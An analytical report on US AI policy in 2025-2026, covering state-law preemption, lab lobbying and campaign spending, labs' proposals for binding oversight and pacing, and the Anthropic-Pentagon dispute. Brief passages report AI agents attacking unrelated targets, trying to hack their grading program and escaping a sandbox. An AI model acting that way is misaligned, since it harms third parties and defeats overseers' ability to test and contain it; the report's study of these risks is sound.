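In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The moratorium was more generous to the labs than OpenAI's own proposal because it required nothing from them in return. Anthropic opposed it as "too blunt an instrument." On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republicans tried again in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress left the language out of that year's defense bill.

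In August 2025 Lehane suggested in a letter to Newsom that California treat a lab as complying with state rules if it had a safety agreement with the federal government or had signed the European Union's code of practice. This was a state-level version of the exchange he had offered OSTP. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 on September 8, saying that it preferred federal rules but that AI would advance before Washington acted. Newsom signed the bill on September 29. OpenAI then praised the parts of the law that could let companies meet some state requirements by following federal standards.

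In December, Trump turned to an executive order on a national AI framework. The order described a race with adversaries for supremacy and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome of those laws and threatened some states' broadband money. The order could not cancel a state law, and Trump asked his advisers to draft legislation that would.

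New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act later that month anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for it while calling for a federal law. In 2026 the state amended the act to match California's law more closely, adopting its $500 million revenue threshold and reducing the penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

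OpenAI's letter to OSTP argued that state laws on frontier models undermine national security, which is hard to reconcile with the company welcoming such laws within a year. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI objected to strict laws and unpredictable liability but could accept light reporting duties. That is a reasonable position for a business, but it has much less to do with China than with what the laws require.

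New York's amendment also makes a patchwork of conflicting state laws seem less likely, because two large states ended up with similar rules without a federal law. A third state could still choose different rules.

### Preemption in 2026

By 2026, lawmakers were asking more of the labs in return for preemption.

| Proposal | What labs would have to do | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exchange, March 2025 | Share information and access if they choose to join | Preempts rules on frontier model security for participants |
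| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nothing | Blocks most AI laws for ten years |
| House draft, June 2026 | Address and disclose catastrophic risks | Blocks laws on developing AI models for three years |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks, and accept that the government may block a release | Overrides state AI laws |

The House draft came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that the draft would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." A state could presumably still regulate how a hospital or an employer uses AI. The three-year limit on preemption would also press Congress to check whether the federal rules were working. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption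 of state laws* (2026) cited a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The Senate talks went further, to a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the bill, which would cover the most advanced models. A company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The senators had published no text and still had to settle who would run the safety tests and how much power the government would have.

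This is closer to what Anthropic wanted in July 2025 than to what OpenAI offered in March. It would also strengthen the national-security argument for preemption, because the federal government would take on the job it stopped the states from doing. By then the heads of the leading labs were calling for some mandatory rules.

### Lobbying and campaign money

The labs' lobbying budgets grew quickly from a low base. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Each spent roughly $3 million in 2025.

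Campaign money soon far exceeded these sums. Most of it went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

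A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not go to elections. Anthropic's gift may still help campaigns, because the nonprofit could use it for other work and save more of its remaining funds for elections.

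Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put total donations at over $180 million by late September 2026, combining both sides and all donations from AI companies, executives and investors. Stan's figure, $79 million across 68 seats, covers only what the super PACs spent on House and Senate races.

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's co-author, who ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. By Stan's account, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42 percent of what the two networks spent on all the primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat may still go to a supporter of regulation.

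A network that Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund spent millions to defeat Bores, who had helped write the law. Brockman's donations are not OpenAI's corporate policy, and the company had spoken well of the law. But other legislators would have had good reason to see the spending as a warning.

The donors probably got less than they hoped for. Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general election race, but the candidate lost. Most Republicans whom either side backed in the closest races also lost. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to remain a patchwork but thinks the new Congress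 could set a federal standard and toughen oversight of the companies.

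## Do the labs ask for binding government control over their own models?

In March 2025, only Anthropic came close to asking for binding government control over its own models. It told OSTP that developers "should be required" to test their models if evidence showed critical national-security risks. OpenAI wanted to cooperate on a "purely voluntary and optional basis," and Google wanted evaluations to be voluntary. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei was asking for a law that would let the government stop Anthropic from releasing or even training a model. OpenAI's leaders also wanted limits but did not say who would enforce them, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had endorsed little more than the principle of human control.

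### The plans of June and July 2026

Before 2026, Anthropic deliberately asked for little government control and supported transparency rules. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained that nobody had known what form the risks would take, so an early law might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he said had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape."

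He now wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. It would work roughly like this:

1. A developer trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power.
2. A qualified outsider tests it for four risks, namely cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorizes and inspects.
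3. The government considers the results and can block the model's deployment if the risks are unacceptable.
4. The law limits this power to the four risks and includes protections against political favoritism.

Much of the evidence would be public. Anthropic's framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have developers publish their safety frameworks, model evaluations and regular risk reports, and an independent evaluator publish a review of them. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would issue the risk reports at least every six months and report serious incidents to the agency within 15 days. The evaluator could have no financial ties to the developer. Since hiring an evaluator creates such a tie, Anthropic also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to keep labs from choosing a lenient one.

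Testing would be mandatory for any model above the threshold, and would no longer depend on existing evidence of danger, as it had in Anthropic's 2025 request. But the government could block only deployment. A lab could still train a dangerous model and use it internally, where two of the four risks, loss of control and automated research, could do the most harm.

OpenAI apparently made its own proposal in the same month. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's blueprint, published in the week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders, that would make CAISI the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models and for measuring how far AI is improving itself. In March 2025 OpenAI had wanted to turn CAISI into a single point of contact for companies. (The blueprint would also write recent state safety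 laws into federal law and then preempt the states.)

By mid-July, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a single US-led body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They disagreed about how much power the US government should have. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release. A standards body need not have that power. Without it, the body could refuse to certify a model, but the developer could still legally release it.

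### Four labs agree to slow down

On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asked for slower AI development, which the July plans had not done. It gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement (RSI). The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

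Amodei's plan had three steps. Each frontier lab would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the same kind of access that employees have, so they could check both the finished models and how the lab trained them. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and asked governments to require it of the other labs. He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress."

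*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the other labs endorsed the idea of a slowdown within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier," and Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of these messages committed a lab to a speed, a date or an evaluator. Endorsing a slowdown was also politically useful, since the midterm elections were 51 days away and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

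### The statements of November 30

Eleven weeks later, on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, the leaders of all three labs spoke again on the same day. Amodei's statement was the most detailed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five principles, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, summarized them:

- Labs assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or to use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
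- The government, or testers it licenses, must test and audit models, and can block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators work inside the labs, as supervisors do in banks.
- Labs wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Labs cannot train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds until safety and security have improved to match.

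The power over training closes the gap in the June plan. Amodei also rejected two things a company might want in exchange for regulation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling," and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness.

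Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that labs should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where to set that threshold, who would check that labs complied, or what would happen to a lab that didn't comply.

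They did propose a measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). Lower is better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter scores 4, and one that gives every correct word one half scores 2. Perplexity is convenient because it is a single number that takes little computation. But further training can make a model much better at hacking without improving its perplexity, and two labs can compare scores only if they use the same text and divide it up in the same way. Language models have also for years been better than people at predicting text, so perplexity cannot directly measure how much smarter than people a model is.

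Hassabis wrote the least. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and that he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right." His statement is compatible with almost any law, including a very weak one.

| Proposal | Who would decide | What they could block | What would be public |
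|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | The government, after outside testing | Deployment | Safety frameworks, evaluations, risk reports and an outside review |
| Amodei, September | Labs and governments together, with evaluators checking | Progress above an agreed rate | Not specified, though evaluators would report incidents |
| Amodei, November | The government or licensed testers | Releases, training, and early use of a model to build the next | Serious incidents, at least |
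| Altman and Brockman, November | "Society" sets the limits; no enforcer named | Passing a capability threshold without enough safeguards | Not specified, though OpenAI has published its perplexity scores |
| Hassabis, November | Governments, through a global pact | Not specified | Not specified |

American bank supervisors keep most of their findings confidential, partly because a bad report could cause a run on the bank. If evaluators worked in AI labs on the same terms, the public could learn very little of what they told the government, unless the law also required them to publish.

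### How much would a wait of 60 to 90 days slow a lab down?

The most concrete of these limits is a waiting period that Amodei proposed in November. The law would make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successor. The delay is meant to keep recursive self-improvement from becoming a loop in which labs immediately use each new model to help build the next.

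The researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait, so the lab would lose only the extra progress the new model would have made possible. If the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one, the lab would lose W × (1 − 1/s) days of progress during a wait of W days.

| Research speed with the new model | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
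|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent faster than with the old one | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The wait therefore delays progress only a little when each model is slightly more useful than the last, but by almost its full length when the improvement is huge. That is a sensible way to slow recursive self-improvement. The wait also limits how quickly models can help build their successors. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait would allow six.

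Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which would allow 26 models a year. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) noted that this is well short of what Amodei recommended for everyone, and attributed the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. It also reported METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as without it. The speedup from one model to the next is probably much smaller. If it is around 10 percent, the wait sets Anthropic back by about a day per model.

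Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer almost indescribably inadequate. He optimistically assumed that a self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days would total at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. Amodei called the 14 days an experiment and a "first small step," and said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait. Two weeks is reasonable for testing whether a lab can keep such a rule, but nearly worthless as a safety measure at today's speeds.

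A law would also have to settle some definitions. A lab could avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. If the wait began at the end of training, as Anthropic's own 14 days do, a lab could use an unfinished model for research before then. Anthropic also exempts safety and security research, which can be hard to tell apart from capability research. For example, a better way of training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful. Embedded evaluators could help enforce that distinction.

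### Could a lab sell the model during the wait?

A lab could apparently still sell a model during the legal wait that Amodei proposed. The wait has the same target as Anthropic's own rule, which bars only "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models." Other parts of his proposed law could block a sale.

Suppose a lab finishes training a model on day 0 and gets permission to sell it on day 30. Without a wait, its researchers can use the model for 30 days before anyone outside the company can. With a 90-day wait, customers get the model 60 days before the lab's researchers may use it to build the next one.

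Anthropic's promise covers only what Anthropic does with its models. Under a law written the same way, a competitor could buy access to a new model on day 30 and use it for its own research while the model's developer had to wait. Anthropic restricts the use of its outputs to train other models, but a competitor could still have the model write code or plan experiments. A law would need to forbid every frontier developer from using the new model in this way until the wait was over.

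The wait would have less effect if a lab held its model back for longer. If the same model stayed inside the company for six months, researchers could use it from day 90 and would still be about three months ahead of the public. A 14-day wait would barely shorten the six-month lag. The real situation in late 2026 was closer to this longer delay. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and VandeHei and Allen relayed a report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their strongest internal models could no longer be released safely.

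The wait would also give a lab more reason to sell a new model quickly, because a model that cannot do capability research is most valuable as a product. Earlier sales would narrow the gap between what insiders and the public can use, but put more pressure on whoever tests the model for release.

### What role does China play?

In 2025, the labs cited China as a reason to move faster, or at least to restrict its access to chips. In the 2026 texts, they cite loss of control over AI as the reason to slow down, and China mostly as a reason to limit how much they slow down.

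The labs' emphasis on national security declined in stages. In June, Amodei still relied largely on national security arguments, writing that Mythos Preview proved AI models to be tools of "global and national strategic consequence." Constantin noted in July that all three plans cited near-term security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. By September, both of Amodei's main reasons for a slowdown concerned AI systems that people might fail to control. In November, Altman and Brockman went further and warned that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." They said AI development could be viewed as a commercial, a national or a human matter, so national security was still part of their argument but less central than in Lehane's letter.

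Amodei was clear about how China limits his plan. He wrote in September that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk." In November he rejected a pause partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. (Constantin had reported in July that he had urged a coordinated pause, so either his view had changed or he distinguished between a pause that everyone observes and one that only some do.)

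The size of the American lead therefore limits how long American labs can wait. According to Parekh, Amodei puts the lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If each 90-day wait set American labs back 45 days, four generations of models would use up a six-month lead. If each set them back nearly the full 90 days, two generations would. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers slowed down or something else widened it, which is why Amodei combined his plan with tighter export controls and, in November, supported three bills on the subject. He also praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline is useful in an emergency but does not commit either country to a pace of AI development.

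National security justifies testing models for weapons risks, but it is also the best reason to keep the tests short. How long they should take depends heavily on the size of the lead. The labs are in the best position to estimate that lead, and they also have a stake in the estimate.

### Is it regulatory capture?

David Sacks, the co-chair of the president's science and technology council, thinks Amodei's plan is an obvious case of regulatory capture. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote after the November essay, arguing that the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have also argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs would preserve their lead.

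Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. A team of ten embedded evaluators might cost $5 million a year, which is trivial for Anthropic but could ruin a startup. But Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and a startup adapting a small model for an insurance company is nowhere near it. For his objection to hold, Sacks would need to show that the threshold would fall over time, which does happen with regulations, or that small companies would suffer indirectly.

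Open models are the strongest example of an indirect effect. Many businesses customize open models because they are cheap, and most of the best ones come from Chinese startups. A developer cannot withdraw published weights if a regulator later changes its mind, so the regulator might well refuse to permit open models near the frontier. Anthropic and OpenAI would then lose some of their cheapest competition. VandeHei and Allen noted the usual reply that models anyone can download and modify are also among the hardest to make safe. A law could be good for both safety and Anthropic's profits.

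The claim about freezing the lead is weaker, at least for the waiting period. Anthropic's version applies to models that advance the frontier, so a company in second place could use a new model for research immediately, as long as it was no better than the leader's. The wait would therefore slow the leader most and help others catch up. Amodei's opposition to broad preemption and liability protection is also evidence against regulatory capture, because a company writing rules for its own benefit would probably have sought both of those first.

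In September, Sacks had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, writing, "If you don't, we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture." Both then took some voluntary steps. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its strongest models that month after an AI agent got out of its sandbox (an isolated system meant to contain it). Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved. A six-week delay is significant when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is temporary, and Amodei described the company's steps as experiments. The labs deserve partial credit by Sacks's test, but he did not give it to them.

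Other critics accept that Amodei is sincere but still distrust the arrangement. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, said in September that the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term." Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, and pointed out that the company asking for a slower race was winning it. This is an argument for a stronger and more independent regulator, and it also applies to the evaluators. Olson reports that skeptics object to METR because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic, and that many safety organizations employ former lab staff and accept free use of the models they study. Some of these organizations might not qualify under the strict rule against financial ties in Anthropic's own June framework.

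### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

Antitrust law gives labs another reason to prefer a government order. Competing companies that agree to improve their products more slowly may be breaking the law, even if their motives are good. Amodei said in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Within a week, on September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

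The subscribers have a difficult case. Companies can usually take similar public positions without breaking antitrust law, so a plaintiff needs evidence that they agreed to act together. Three endorsements within nine hours of Amodei's essay look coordinated, but the three executives could equally have been reacting to it independently. The subscribers would also have to show that they were harmed, for example by paying the same price for a model that improved more slowly.

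Even a weak lawsuit could discourage the labs from discussing specific limits with each other. A statute would largely remove the problem, since a lab that waits 90 days because the law requires it has not made an agreement with anyone. This gives the labs a legitimate reason to ask for binding rules as well as making voluntary commitments. Amodei gave a simpler reason in November: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Altman and Brockman likewise argued that without shared rules, cautious labs would fall behind.

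### How did the government answer?

On September 29, the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House under which they would police themselves. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended industry-wide steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. OpenAI similarly says in *Our principles* that it expects periods when it will need to "collaborate with governments" to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds. Unlike an FAA for AI, collaboration leaves the final decision with the company.

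The administration's response also included an executive order issued the same day and a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence. An executive order can direct federal agencies and use powers Congress has already granted, but it cannot create a general power to stop a private company from training or releasing a model, which is what Amodei wanted by November.

The choice of the intelligence director also fits poorly with his comparison to the FAA. The FAA publishes the safety orders it issues to airlines and manufacturers, so passengers and competitors can read them. Intelligence agencies have better information about foreign hackers and AI programs, but they classify much of their work. A lab that asks for government oversight on national-security grounds has reason to expect that the government might give intelligence agencies part of the job.

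On December 2, VandeHei and Allen wrote that there had been "no new laws, no real enforcement" in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. The Senate's bill to block unsafe models, which was still unpublished, came closest to creating the power he had asked for.

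## What happened when the military wanted terms that a lab refused?

Months before Amodei asked for a law that could stop Anthropic from releasing a model, the company refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for every lawful purpose. It insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the declaration was legal.

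### How the labs came to work for the military

OpenAI and Google had both once ruled out much military work. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025. Hassabis and a colleague defended the change by citing global competition for AI leadership and saying that companies should help governments with national security. Five weeks later, Google made a similar argument to OSTP for overriding state laws.

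Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to Amodei's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The rest of the history, most of it undisputed, comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the Northern District of California. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025, the Department of War started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic also got a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

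In the summer of 2025 the department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years. By January 2026 the company's terms for the military already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations.

Anthropic hands a finished Claude Gov model to the department or one of its contractors, which runs it on systems that Anthropic cannot enter. Anthropic cannot change the model, switch it off or see what users ask. An update means replacing the whole model, and the department and its cloud providers test each new one before using it. Anthropic's limits on use were therefore only promises in a contract, and Anthropic would probably not have known if the department had broken them.

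### The two uses that Anthropic refused

In the fall of 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its staff. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two that had always been in its terms for the military. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract contain an "any lawful use" clause.

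Amodei exchanged drafts and arguments with Under Secretary Emil Michael for three months. He defended the limit on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for it and that a mistake could kill the wrong people. Surveillance needed a limit, he argued, because AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address," and because Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

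Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the military's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. OpenAI had wanted the government to use the same law to get gas turbines for data centers.

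These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to have in military systems, while the second implies that the military can't do without it.

Amodei refused on February 26 in language similar to Anthropic's policy submissions. He wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat autocratic adversaries. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he said AI could undermine democratic values in a few cases. He said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the terms.

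### Should a supplier be able to set limits?

The department's case rests on democratic control. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war, and commanders answer to both, but no one elected Anthropic. If every supplier added its own limits, officers would have to learn different rules for each product, and a company could change its rules when it disliked a new president. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

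The limits would also be difficult to apply in borderline cases. If a system detected a missile launcher and fired at it faster than an officer could approve the shot, that might count as lethal autonomous warfare or as ordinary defense. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. A commander in battle could not reasonably depend on a supplier answering the phone, though Anthropic may have meant the arrangement as flexibility.

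Anthropic's argument about weapons is close to an ordinary product warning, such as an engine maker's warning that an engine is unsafe above a certain altitude. A buyer would be unwise to ignore such a warning. The argument would no longer apply if a later model were reliable enough.

The argument about surveillance would hold even if Claude had no flaws. Federal agencies can buy records of Americans' movements from data brokers without a warrant. No agency has enough analysts to follow millions of people through those records, but a language model could do much of the work. A contract that allows "all lawful uses" could therefore permit a kind of surveillance that Congress never decided to allow. A fair reply is that Congress should fix this, not a software company, but Congress had not done so when the department wanted the contract signed.

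The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The department also argued that law and military policy already covered Anthropic's concerns, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. If so, the limits would have restricted the department little, and Anthropic would have given up little by trusting it. Both sides apparently cared more about who would decide future cases than about these two uses.

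The department is right that a supplier should not run military operations. But a limit written into a contract in advance does not give the supplier a veto over an operation, and a buyer who dislikes the limit can buy something else. The democratic argument is a good reason for the department to stop buying Claude, but a much weaker reason to punish Anthropic for declining to sell it without the limit.

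### The ban

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the military six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

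The formal justification came afterward, in a four-page memo that Michael dated March 2. Hegseth signed the determination the next day. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. He wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and because its leaders had questioned one use of Claude during active operations. The second complaint came from a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

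On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote.

### What OpenAI and Google did

OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic. Altman said the department agreed with OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favor of human responsibility for the use of force, and that the contract included them. The contract also let the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes and defined the limits largely by existing law and policy. A few days later, after criticism, OpenAI added wording against intentional surveillance of Americans.

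OpenAI could thus claim nearly the same principles as Anthropic and still give the department the clause it wanted. But a limit that repeats the law protects people only where the law already does, and Anthropic had complained that the law had gaps. OpenAI also said it would rely on its own safety software. Amodei, who had a competitor's reason to criticize it, dismissed this as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Anthropic's limits had no technical enforcement, so software that OpenAI controlled could in principle do more than Anthropic's contract did. OpenAI said publicly that it opposed Anthropic's designation, even though OpenAI stood to gain from it. Canadian Lawyer relayed a Wall Street Journal report that xAI had also accepted the department's terms.

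Google's Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil in December 2025. The department demanded the "all lawful uses" clause from Anthropic for the same platform, so Google had probably accepted it or something close to it. More than 100 Google employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for limits on military use of Gemini similar to Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). Employees of Google and OpenAI later filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic.

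### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws with different routes for appeal, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained to contractors.

| | Procurement law of 2010 (Section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
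| Early ruling | March 26: blocked the designation and the wider bans | April 8: refused to pause the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, 2–1 |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |

Under the 2010 law, a supply chain risk is the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Congress was worried about hostile suppliers in a global market. Lin concluded that Anthropic did not fit this definition, that the government had not given the company a proper chance to respond, and that the real motive was to punish the company for publicly criticizing the department.

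She had considerable evidence about the motive. Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's ideology when they announced the bans. The department had raised no supply chain concern during two years of work under the same two limits. Its explanation also changed. In mid-March Michael declared that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not do this, the government said it feared that the company would secretly corrupt a future version. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining reason was that it did not trust the company.

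Lin also noted that the government kept looking for ways to work with Anthropic. In April, officials discussed using Claude Mythos Preview, and the press reported that the NSA, which is part of the department, had begun deploying it. Lin wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," but she left the department free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit gave the department much more deference. In April, it refused to pause the designation, weighing financial harm to one company against judges managing how the military gets AI "during an active military conflict." Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Judge Neomi Rao. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C.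 Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also rejected the retaliation claim. Katsas pointed to the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation, as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

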